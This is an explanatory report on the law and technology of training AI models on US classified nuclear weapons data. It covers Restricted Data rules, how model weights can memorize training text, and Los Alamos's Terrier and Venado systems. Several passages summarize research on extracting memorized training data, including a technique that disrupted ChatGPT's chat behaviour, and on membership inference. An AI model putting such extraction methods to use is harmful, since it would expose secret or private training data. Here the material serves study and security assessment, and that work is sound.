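# Training frontier AI models on classified nuclear weapons data

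## Restricted Data, model weights and how the two can meet

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. The laboratories hold classified reports, test records, drawings and computer codes going back to the Manhattan Project. They already run commercial language models on classified networks, and the NNSA says it will need to train models on its classified datasets. Training would change the models. US secrecy law was developed around documents and hardware, and there is no settled public answer on whether a model trained on classified nuclear data is itself a nuclear secret, who owns it, which cleared employees may use it, or how the government could release or destroy it.

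### Information that starts out classified

Most classified US government information is secret because an official decided it should be. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), an official with "original classification authority" judges that disclosure would damage national security and picks a level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, or Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official also sets a date for declassification. Information classified this way is called National Security Information. The Department of Defense's *Classification* (2020), a chapter of its nuclear weapons handbook, describes this as one of two separate systems of classified information.

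Nuclear weapons information falls under the other system, set out in the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data (RD) as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Weaponization and Weapons Production and Military Use Working Group* (1997), written by a panel made up largely of weapons specialists, explains that the department and its predecessors had consistently read "all data" to mean that such information is secret from the moment someone creates it, whether or not anyone stamps it. Specialists call this "born classified", though the report notes that the phrase appears nowhere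 in the Act.

The panel wanted to drop the idea. It had suited a country guarding first a monopoly and then a lead over the Soviet Union, but by 1997 the department had so many classification guides (detailed written lists of which facts are secret) that officials almost never needed it. The panel proposed that officials should have to justify secrecy each time, as they do under the executive order. The department's present regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), usually known as Part 1045, follows this proposal only in part. The department presumes that new information fitting the definition is RD until the director of its Office of Classification rules on it. The director may classify the information only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director weighs factors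 including how widely known the information already is, whether it would help another state or a terrorist group to build a weapon, and what the public would gain from it. If significant doubt about the need for secrecy remains, the director may not classify the information.

The Act's definition makes no exception for private people, so a physicist working from library books could in principle write down RD. Under Part 1045, however, information that someone generates privately, outside a government contract, becomes RD only when the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy decides so in writing. Neither may delegate the decision, and the department must then publish a notice of it. A weapons laboratory training a model for the government works under the presumption of secrecy from the start. If a company derived weapons information by itself, with its own commercial model, that information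 would not, on the regulation's wording, be RD until the secretary or deputy made such a decision.

Part 1045 lists areas that officials presume to be unclassified, such as basic physics, civilian power reactors and generic weapons effects, and areas they presume to be RD, such as detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones. Subject matter does not settle every case, however, because facts that are unclassified separately can be classified in combination. Officials may classify by association, when two or more facts together reveal a classified one, and by compilation, when a large number of similar items gains enough value from its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" to merit classification. A training dataset is a large selection of items, so a laboratory that left out every document marked RD could not be sure that its dataset was unclassified. Leaked text on the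 open internet may also still be RD, because unauthorized publication does not by itself declassify anything.

The Act has a second category, Formerly Restricted Data (FRD), which is still classified despite its name. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for document reviewers, gives its history. Under the 1946 Act, the soldiers who stored and maintained nuclear weapons needed the same "Q" clearance as the people who designed them, but the process was too slow for the armed forces, which rotated their staff often. In 1954 Congress let the energy and defense authorities jointly remove from RD information that relates mainly to the military use of the weapons, such as stockpile quantities, deployment locations and yields. Under the U.S. Code's *Control of Information*, the part of the Act that governs these transfers, FRD can go to a foreign government only under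 a formal agreement for cooperation.

| | Restricted Data | Formerly Restricted Data | National Security Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | Atomic Energy Act | Executive Order 13526 |
| How information enters | By fitting the Act's definition | By joint decision of the energy and defense departments | By decision of an authorized official |
| Who can declassify the information | Energy department | Both departments together | The classifying authority |
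| Declassification on a preset date | Never | Never | Yes, unless exempt |

Congress reinforced the bottom row of the table in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) bars the energy secretary from applying the executive order's automatic declassification if the secretary finds that it could release RD documents. The Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule published in May, provided for Part 1045 to expire five years after 13 July 2026 unless the department extends it. The department said it would withdraw the direct final rule if it received significant adverse comments by 29 June. Expiry would remove the department's procedures but leave the Act's definition of RD in place.

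### Nuclear weapon data and its compartments

The laboratories work under DOE Order 452.8A, the Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), which the deputy secretary approved on 5 August 2026 to replace a 2011 order. "Nuclear weapon data" covers all Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) and the Restricted Data (RD) that concerns nuclear explosives, weapons and their components, from theory and design to storage and effects. RD on uranium enrichment, for instance, is not nuclear weapon data.

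Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information is a Defense Department label for Secret and Top Secret RD that reveals how a fission or thermonuclear bomb, warhead or test device works, or how its components are designed. The label does not cover arming, fuzing and firing systems, limited-life components, or the total quantities of fissile, fusion and explosive material. Service personnel have to set, test or replace many of these items, and would be shut out if the label covered them.

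The department also runs three active compartments, known as Sigmas, which add a further need-to-know restriction. Sigma 14 covers the vulnerability of US weapons to deliberate unauthorized detonation, or to someone blocking their authorized use. Sigma 15 covers the design and function of use control systems, which let an authorized user fire a weapon and stop or delay anybody else. Sigma 20 covers "crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices and how to make them. Two companion orders approved on the same day set the handling rules. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) applies to Sigma 14 and 15, and its *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026) applies to Sigma 20. Order 452.8A abolished a fourth compartment, Sigma 18, which had held complete weapon designs and the computer codes for designing them.

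A clearance alone does not give a person access to any of this information. Someone must also have determined that the person has a need to know, meaning that they require specific classified information for a lawful and authorized government task. Order 452.8A allows nuclear weapon data only on networks whose controls restrict each person to the information covered by their need to know, clearance and Sigma authorizations. Sigma data may not go on SIPRNet, the defense department's Secret-level network. Administrators can meet the access rule for files by setting permissions on each one, but whether anyone can meet it for a trained model depends on how the classified text got into the system.

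The department's controls apply to "matter", which the order defines as any combination of documents or material regardless of physical form, "including electronic and digital", so the electronic form of model weights does not exempt them. However, the order does not mention artificial intelligence or model weights, and neither do Part 1045's definitions and classification procedures or the Act's provisions on controlling information. This is weak evidence about what the department has decided, because rulings on particular kinds of information go into classification guides. Many guides are classified, and agencies must restrict even the unclassified ones to people with a need to know, so a guide could include a topic on weights without the public knowing.

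### What a model is made of

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which token, a word or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. The program's code is fairly short. Nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another lies in its weights, the numbers it uses in the multiplications and additions that turn input into output. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in files that anyone with access can copy.

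Training is the process that sets these numbers. The software takes a passage from the training text, feeds the model the opening, and compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next. It scores the prediction with a quantity called the loss, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the passage begins "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is then 1.61. The software next calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. These values together make up the gradient, and the software uses it to shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

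new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

After enough steps, "Paris" might have a probability of 0.5, which would bring the loss down to 0.69. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens to produce a base model, a general-purpose model that they can then specialize. They can do this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller chosen dataset, or by continued pretraining, which runs the original next-token procedure on new raw text, such as an archive of technical reports.

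Each training passage slightly adjusts the same weights, which end up holding the combined effect of all the passages rather than a separate record of each. But one effective way to reduce the loss on a passage is to adjust the weights until the model can reproduce it word for word. This is called memorization, and researchers have recovered verbatim training text from finished models, including commercial ones.

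Inference is the use of a trained model. The program takes in text, computes the next token, adds it to the input and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during inference. The machine holds the text of the conversation, and the intermediate results computed from it, in temporary memory.

### Four ways for classified text to reach a model

In the simplest case, a cleared employee types or pastes a classified paragraph into a prompt. The model holds the paragraph in temporary memory while it computes an answer, and its weights don't change. That memory is freed when the session ends. The answer remains, along with any records the operator chose to keep, typically the conversation history, security logs and backups. If the answer restates the secret, it needs its own classification markings. Some products also save notes from one conversation as text and insert them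 into later prompts. Ordinary rules for classified files fit all of these records. Text from a prompt reaches the weights only if someone later uses the stored conversations as training data, so the policy on reusing logs matters more than the prompt itself.

Retrieval automates the pasting. Beforehand, software cuts an archive into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers arranged so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and copies them into the prompt. The model uses these passages to answer, and its weights do not change. The archive and the index remain after the session, and the index needs its own protection because it holds the passages or numbers computed from them. Retrieval suits the network rule in Order 452.8A fairly well, since the software can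 check a reader's authorizations before it searches and exclude everything the reader may not see. An administrator who removes a document from the archive and the index also removes it from all later retrievals. Association remains a problem because an answer can combine passages that were each harmless at a lower level into a statement that belongs at a higher one.

Engineers can train an adapter on classified text without changing the base model's weights. They freeze the base model and train a small set of additional weights that adjust its calculations. In a common design called low-rank adaptation, they train two thin grids, *B* and *A*, and add their product to a large grid of frozen weights, *W*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Thin grids with an inner width of 8 hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4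 percent as many. Whatever the adapter took from the classified text is in that small file, and it remains there after the session ends and the machine is turned off. Without the file, the base model is identical to the original. A laboratory could keep one adapter for each compartment and load only the one a given user is authorized to use, which is a workable but coarse way to enforce need to know. The separation lasts only until somebody merges the adapter into the base weights to simplify running the model, because the merged copy's own weights then include the changes learned from the classified text.

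When engineers train all the weights, by fine-tuning or continued pretraining, every step can alter every weight, so the effect of a single report is spread across the whole file and mixed with the effects of everything else. The result is a nuclear-trained model, one whose weights have been changed by training on RD or FRD. A base model running with an adapter trained on such data is also a nuclear-trained model for as long as the two are together. After the session, whatever the model absorbed remains in every copy and potentially in every derivative model that someone later makes from it. The by-products remain too: the prepared training text, intermediate copies of the weights that engineers save in case a run fails, and the optimizer's running records of past gradients. Nobody can delete one report from the weights as they would from an archive. The dependable remedy is to go back to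 a copy saved before the report went in and repeat the training without it.

An administrator can control who uses a model but not which of its absorbed facts each user can get, because the facts aren't stored in separate places that could have their own permissions. Filters on questions and answers can reduce the problem, but they have to recognize classified content however it is worded, whereas a file permission only has to identify the file. If a laboratory trains one model on both Sigma 15 and Sigma 20 material, the cautious course is to limit access to people who hold both authorizations and have a need to know for all of the material, which may be very few people.

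### When weights count as classified matter

No public rule or ruling states that weights trained on RD are RD. That conclusion is an inference from two definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 1045 defines information as "facts, data, or knowledge", separate from the medium that holds it, and classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. Information therefore stays classified whatever medium holds it. If someone can get RD out of a set of weights, the weights reveal RD and are classified matter at the level of what they reveal.

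The older rules already cover things that nobody can read as they stand, which weakens the objection that model weights are only unreadable numbers. Order 452.8A counts exposed film as a document whether or not anyone has developed it. The image on undeveloped film appears only after chemical processing, much as a model's text appears only when someone runs the model. Part 1045 also addresses new matter that paraphrases classified content or generates it "in new form", so failing to reproduce the original wording would not exempt a model.

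A better objection is that weights may not hold everything in the training data, whereas exposed film holds the whole picture. A model trained on ten thousand classified reports might reproduce some of them closely, give the gist of others, and retain only vocabulary and report-writing style from the rest. Neither definition makes matter classified merely because its maker used classified sources. A cleared physicist can write an unclassified textbook after a career spent reading secrets, and reviewers judge the textbook by its contents. On that reading, weights that reveal no RD are not RD, whatever went into the training. But it is hard to show that weights reveal no RD. A reviewer can read an entire textbook but cannot check every output a model could produce, and a model that reveals nothing in answer to one question may reveal RD when the question is worded differently.

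Under Part 1045, anyone holding matter that potentially contains RD must protect it at the highest level it might warrant and mark it as a working paper. A trained RD classifier must review it before it leaves the group that made it, before it is permanently filed, or once the group has kept it for more than 180 days since the last change. The classifier must work from a classification guide or a marked source document. If no guidance fits, the question goes to the director of the Office of Classification, who has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information and, if none does, 90 days from receipt to report a new decision. In the meantime, the matter must be protected as at least Secret RD. A laboratory that trained a model on RD would therefore have to protect the weights before anyone had shown that they reveal any RD. Releasing them later would depend on how much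 of the training text people can recover from the model.

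## What can be read back out of a trained model

To find out what a model has kept, researchers usually give it the opening of a passage from its training text and check whether it continues in the original words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where the weights hold the passage in some form, from extraction, where the passage appears in the output. People often confuse the two. Researchers mostly infer memorization from extraction, but weights can also hold text that nobody has managed to extract.

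Short matches between a model's output and a training document are weak evidence of memorization, because any fluent model will sometimes produce the same common phrases. The usual minimum is 50 consecutive tokens, or about 37 English words. The prompt must not contain the text being tested for, since a chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it was in its training data. Long matches are stronger evidence because a model's probability of producing a passage is the product of its probabilities for the separate tokens. Even at 90 percent per token, it would produce a given 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005), and a model rarely sustains probabilities that high on prose it has not memorized.

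### Early results

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in 2021 that language models reproduce training examples verbatim. Their follow-up, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that memorization grew with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data, and the length of the passage's opening that the researchers supplied as a prompt. The growth was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in one of these factors added roughly the same amount of memorization, whatever the starting value. When the group repeated the analysis on other model families, it again found a clear effect of size, but the effect of duplicates was less regular and depended on peculiarities of each training set.

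Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that an attacker can extract training data without already knowing it. They recovered gigabytes of it from models including Pythia, LLaMA and ChatGPT. Alignment, the additional training that teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant, made the text harder to extract but did not remove it from the weights. Existing techniques were enough for unaligned models. ChatGPT, which had been aligned, rarely reproduced training data in normal use, but a new technique that disrupted its chat behaviour made it do so 150 times as often.

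### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text could be extracted from individual books, because averages over large samples can hide big differences between documents. The researchers tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others had used for training. Starting a new passage about every ten characters in each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

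Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, passed this test on only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3. Yet the extracted passages covered about 96 percent of the first *Harry Potter* novel and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. For 43 percent of *Harry Potter*, the model would give the exact continuation at least half the time. When the researchers supplied just the first few words of the novel and let the model continue from its own output, it produced a nearly identical copy of the whole 304-page book. Coverage of most of the 200 books was under 2 percent, and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, it was below 0.4 percent.

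Two checks suggest that these matches reflect stored text. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole books still under copyright. They also tested the Llama models on four books published after Meta had finished collecting its data. Almost nothing passed the threshold except copyright notices and famous quotations, which appear all over the internet.

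Model size explains only part of the variation in memorization. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 memorized much less than the 70-billion one, but models of similar size from different companies also differed widely. Llama 3.1 70B memorized 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, against about 4 percent for a DeepSeek model and 6 percent for a Qwen model. Popular books are probably memorized most because so many copies and quotations of them are online. In a classified archive, the nearest equivalent would be text that recurs, such as standard safety paragraphs, successive drafts of one report, and findings that later reports copy. A report that exists in a single version and that nobody quotes would probably be memorized less, like *Sandman Slim*.

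### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the total amount of information that a model can store. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random text has no grammar or subject matter to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it. Choosing one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits of information, which makes 704 bits for a sequence of 64. If a trained model gives the sequence a probability *p*, anyone with the model can encode the sequence in −log₂ *p* bits, and the saving is the amount the model has memorized:

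memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ *p*)

If a model guesses evenly among the tokens, −log₂ *p* is 704 bits and the saving is zero. When the model predicts every token with certainty, −log₂ *p* falls to 0, which means the model has memorized all 704 bits.

As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across models of different shapes, the average maximum was 3.51 bits per parameter with weights stored in 16 bits and 3.83 with weights stored in 32. Morris and colleagues put the figure at about 3.6 for this family of models.

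Other methods give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to a different family of small models, using random labels, and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. For made-up facts, the usual estimate is about 2 bits per parameter, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) attributes to Allen-Zhu and Li.

These figures allow a rough comparison with a laboratory's archive. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 150 million tokens of laboratory text, the figure for the Chandler project that a later section describes. A token of English averages about 4 bytes:

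model capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 3.6 GB

laboratory text = 150 million × 4 bytes = 0.6 GB

On this estimate, the model could hold the text six times over. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it could hold 0.8 GB. The text would probably need less space than this comparison assumes, because the capacity figure measures information after compression and English prose compresses well. Capacity therefore should not prevent a model from storing the whole archive.

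But 3.6 GB is only an upper limit. It is extrapolated 400-fold, from measurements on models with at most 20 million parameters to a model with 8 billion. The small models also had nothing else to learn and trained for a million steps, whereas a commercial base model's capacity is already in use before any further training. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, 100,000 times the amount used in the laboratory. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to replace that material with general patterns.

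However, a model that has already been trained can still store new data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) took a small model they had already trained on Wikipedia text and trained all its weights again on random sequences. It stored 3.95 bits per parameter, about as much as a model trained from scratch, so new material can evidently displace old. A laboratory would want to stop training long before the model reached that limit, because by then it would probably have lost the general ability that made it worth adapting.

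An adapter can store much less. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on their small model. They estimate that an adapter of rank 16 (the rank is the inner width of its thin grids) on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at least 10 MB. That is about 3,000 pages of plain text, or a sixtieth of the 0.6 GB in the example. It could hold some reports in full, but probably not the whole archive word for word.

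### Further training on confidential records

A weapons laboratory would most likely start from an existing model and train it further. The closest public evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have done this with patient records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested Meditron-7B, a version of Llama 2 that its developers had further pretrained on medical text. Given 50 tokens of a clinical guideline from that text, Meditron-7B reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the original in 8.85 percent of cases, compared with 0.55 percent for ordinary Llama 2. The 70-billion-parameter Meditron did so in 14.35 percent.

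These rates need careful interpretation because 192 of the 400 guideline matches the researchers read were the same website disclaimer. For full-text research articles, the rate was only 0.11 percent for Meditron-7B and 0.05 percent for Llama 2. The test therefore failed to recover most articles after continued pretraining, but it repeatedly recovered the disclaimer, which appeared throughout the guidelines.

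Li and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. Its first diagnosis was then correct in 54.8 percent of cases, up from 48.6 percent. It also reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, including 901 names. Given 500 tokens of a record, it produced a 50-token run of the original in 5.47 percent of cases. It had done so in 1.63 percent of cases before fine-tuning, presumably because hospital notes follow templates that a good model can predict. Reports from weapons laboratories follow templates too, so a test of a model trained on nuclear data would need to compare it with its base model.

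Memorization also depends on the number of passes over the training data. In a related model, Med-Llama-3, it had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. The rate of 30-token matches was 7.53 percent at the seventh pass and 11.61 percent at the tenth, by which time accuracy had started to fall. Stopping at the seventh pass would have avoided about a third of the memorization, but that version, the most accurate and the one a hospital or laboratory would most want to keep, had already memorized a good deal.

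In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement in which three participants each train on their own text and share only the changes to the weights. They added real medical records to the training data, including ten copies each of a random 30 percent of them. Memorization occurred even though the participants did not share their text, and it increased with every round of training. Training small adapters instead of all the weights reduced it by up to a factor of ten. When the participants trained all the weights, a 1-billion-parameter Llama memorized more than a 3-billion-parameter one, an exception to the rule that larger models memorize more.

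In a further experiment, with all the data in one place, they varied the rank of an adapter on the 3-billion-parameter model. The percentages show how often the model reproduced the next 50 tokens of a record exactly:

| Adapter rank | Records included once | Records included ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.31% |
| 64 | 0.31% | 21.05% |
| 256 | 0.57% | 48.95% |
| 1,024 | 0.63% | 49.81% |

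Repetition greatly increased verbatim memorization in the largest adapters but had little effect in the smallest. Accuracy on medical questions varied much less, from 51 to 54 percent, and was highest at rank 256. A laboratory that removed duplicates and used a small adapter could therefore avoid most verbatim memorization with a modest loss in performance, if the same results held for its documents. Finding the duplicates would be harder in an archive where reports quote and revise each other.

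Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers in an adapter's training data and measured how many of each number's 26.4 bits the adapter stored after three passes through the data. It stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. A single appearance narrowed 90 million possibilities to about 4 million, while sixteen narrowed them to about six. When the researchers trained the same adapter by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers that it generates itself, it stored none of the numbers, because the model never generated the right digits and so was never rewarded for them.

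### Facts and inferences

An eight-digit number is far too short to count as a match in a 50-token test of verbatim recall. This is a serious gap for classification because Part 1045 protects information in any wording, and a single figure, such as a stockpile quantity, can itself be classified. A model could fail every test of verbatim recall and still output the correct figure in different wording.

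*FictionalQA* (2025) is a dataset for studying this difference. Its documents are invented, so a model cannot have learned their contents elsewhere. Before training on them, the models in the study could complete almost none of the endings. With repeated passes, they began to complete the documents word for word, and the strongest models eventually memorized all of them. In the first few passes, before they had memorized the documents, the models got better at predicting other invented documents that the researchers had held back. This suggests that they could pick up facts and style from the collection before they could recite it.

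Li and colleagues removed answer options from multiple-choice medical exam questions and asked models to supply them. Med-Llama-3, which had been fine-tuned on the questions, reproduced the exact option in 15 percent of cases, against about 6 percent for ordinary Llama 3. The two models hardly differed on runs of 30 tokens, at 4.2 and 3.1 percent. A test for long matches alone would have missed most of what Med-Llama-3 had memorized.

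A model can also produce a correct statement that was never in its training data. Morris and colleagues give the example of 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number that a model might have memorized or calculated. In weapons work, a model could combine two unclassified facts into a classified one, and the output alone would not show whether it had recalled the answer or worked it out. To find out, researchers need a second model trained the same way but without the document in question.

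*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) made such a comparison with a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers found passages that the model could complete verbatim, many of them licences and other boilerplate. They deleted every exact copy of 1,000 of these passages from the training data and trained again. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. The completions were only 25 tokens long, and near-copies or predictable wording may account for many of them. A model may therefore reproduce wording from a document that was deleted from its training data, so a verbatim completion does not prove that the model saw that exact text.

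Weights that yield Restricted Data arguably reveal it whether the model learned it in classified training or inferred it, but the remedy depends on which happened. Restoring a copy from before the classified training does not help if the base model could reach the same conclusion by itself.

### What a failed extraction leaves open

Models never reproduce most of their training text, and they reproduce very little of it in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested Comma, a model trained on an open collection of 2 trillion tokens. When the researchers prompted it with openings from that collection, 13.6 percent of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of it. With generic prompts, almost none did. Morris and colleagues found that once they had removed all duplicates and made the training set large enough, their models completed training passages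 no more often than unseen passages, so the apparent extraction was due to the text being predictable.

These results support the view that weights do not simply contain their training data, but they don't show that any particular passage is absent. For example, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with openings of 50 tokens, and nearly 80 percent from the same weights with openings of 800 tokens.

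Further training can also expose hidden text. Cooper, who also led the book study, describes earlier experiments in which fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data made it reproduce parts of newspaper articles from its original training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a recent paper on fine-tuned commercial models, reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of some books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. The paper also lacks the controls needed to show how many matches arose by chance. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

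Training a model on new material does not reliably remove text it has already memorized. Meditron-7B produced 50-token runs from the clinical guidelines in 8.85 percent of cases before it was fine-tuned on exam questions and in 7.90 percent afterward. Comma produced long matches in 13.6 percent of outputs, compared with 11.4 percent for a version trained on another 30 billion tokens, mostly to teach it Danish. However, a third of that version's new training mixture came from the original collection, which may have helped preserve the memorized text.

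It can sometimes be possible to detect that a model was trained on a passage even when nobody can extract the passage from its weights. Membership inference tests whether a given passage was in the training data, usually based on how low the model's loss on it is. Morris and colleagues scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with some models from which they could extract nothing. An outsider who already had a passage and suspected that a laboratory's archive contained it might use such a test to confirm this.

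A laboratory could test its own model better than an outsider could, because it has the training text. It could prompt the model with the real opening of every document, at several lengths, and compare the results with those of the base model. This should find many of the long passages that the model can reproduce verbatim, but it would reveal much less about single figures or about facts that the model can put into new words. The later discussion of declassification considers whether unlearning or differential privacy could offer more.

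## Searching classified archives without training on them: Terrier and Venado at Los Alamos

A laboratory can let a language model use classified reports without training it on them. Los Alamos does this with Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that searches more than two million documents and gives a model the relevant passages along with the user's question. The model's weights do not change, so it does not memorize the archive. But the system produces many other classified files, and its operators must still ensure that each answer contains only information the user is allowed to know.

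### From paper archive to chatbot

Los Alamos keeps its weapons records in the National Security Research Center, a classified library with tens of millions of items. *Titan on the Red* (Ali, 2021), by the library's director, reported that staff had digitized less than 10 percent of the items and catalogued less than 10 percent of those digitized. Another 2.4 million digitized documents were not searchable, and staff would have needed more than 400 years to catalogue them. Titan on the Red was also the name of a planned search system for the laboratory's classified, or "red", network, and the system was apparently the forerunner of Terrier.

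The work starts with turning scanned pages into text. Bartman (2026) explains in *Fetching for knowledge* that older character-recognition software often misread the pages. These errors led to wrong metadata (descriptive details such as subject and keywords), so documents were badly indexed. The Terrier team has since rescanned documents with better software. Language models then summarize the documents, identify keywords and extract metadata, which weapons experts can review.

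The metadata goes into a knowledge graph, a map of weapons concepts and the relationships between them, which engineers originally built by interviewing weapons experts. Bartman (2025), in *Mapping knowledge for machines*, gives the example of a search for "stinky pizza". A simple search may find only documents that contain the phrase, but software with a map of pizza concepts can connect the smell to certain cheeses and also return documents about gorgonzola. With the weapons graph, a physicist's search can find reports in which engineers or manufacturers used another word for the same thing. The graph itself may need protection, since the link between two concepts can be classified.

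*Revealing Hidden Data at Scale Using AI*, a set of Los Alamos slides (Ham, 2026), ranks security and enforcing need to know as Terrier's most important task. While loading each document, the software links it to need-to-know access groups, which other data-governance bodies help define. Bartman says that checking users' clearances and need to know was one of the obstacles the team had to overcome before launch.

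Neither Bartman nor Ham explains when the check takes place. Checking before the search is safest, because a passage that never enters the prompt cannot leak into the answer. An early check still depends on correct labels. If the software assigned groups partly from the markings on a scanned page, one misread marking could expose the document to the wrong people.

Terrier answers a user's question from the documents it finds and links to them. The user can ask follow-up questions or open the originals to check the answer. The links matter because a model can misread a passage it has just received, or fill a gap with something plausible. In March 2026, Ham still listed preventing hallucinations (confident but false statements) among Terrier's challenges. Terrier also covers only two million documents, at most about a tenth of an archive that numbers in the tens of millions.

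Ham says the chatbot's language model is easy to swap for another, which fits a design where the weapons knowledge comes from the archive. Neither account mentions training the chat model on classified text. Ham does mention "specialized models" that analyze and structure incoming documents, but doesn't explain how the laboratory made them. If engineers tuned any of these smaller models on classified pages, then those models were trained on nuclear weapons data, even if the chatbot was not.

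### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos also runs a much better-known model on a classified network. In January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's o-series, models that reason through a problem before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. It planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. OpenAI's announcement does not specify who conducts the review or whether those researchers can see the laboratories' prompts.

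The fullest public account of the installation is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by a reporter who visited in January 2026. According to Vox, OpenAI staff arrived in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published that month, described Venado as moving to a classified network, while Vox dates the move to August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running there and listed plutonium aging among the intended research subjects.

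Vox concludes that the chatbot can now reach some of the most closely guarded US data on nuclear weapons, but the laboratory has not claimed this in its announcements. A model on a classified network can read whatever a user pastes into it, but it can open files only if administrators connect it to them and grant permission. Vox also describes a tape library at Los Alamos with nuclear data too sensitive to put on an accessible network. Ham's slides of March 2026 list the integration of Terrier with Venado as "coming soon", so the models on Venado were probably not yet searching Terrier's archive then.

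The public evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI's models run on a classified network and that people use them for weapons research, but not that the government has trained them on secrets. Two other statements could suggest such training. A February slide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) mentions a Los Alamos system "with classified Open AI models", which could mean that the weights are classified or, equally, that ordinary models run on a classified machine. Vox writes that data from more than 1,000 US nuclear tests "is now training data for artificial intelligence", but does not name the models. Weapons scientists train many specialized programs on measurements, so this does not show that anyone changed the weights of o3.

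### An unchanged model and the classified files around it

Inference does not change a model's weights. An administrator can confirm this by computing a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short number that depends on every bit of the file. If the hash matches the one computed at installation, the file is almost certainly unchanged and contains nothing from prompts entered since then.

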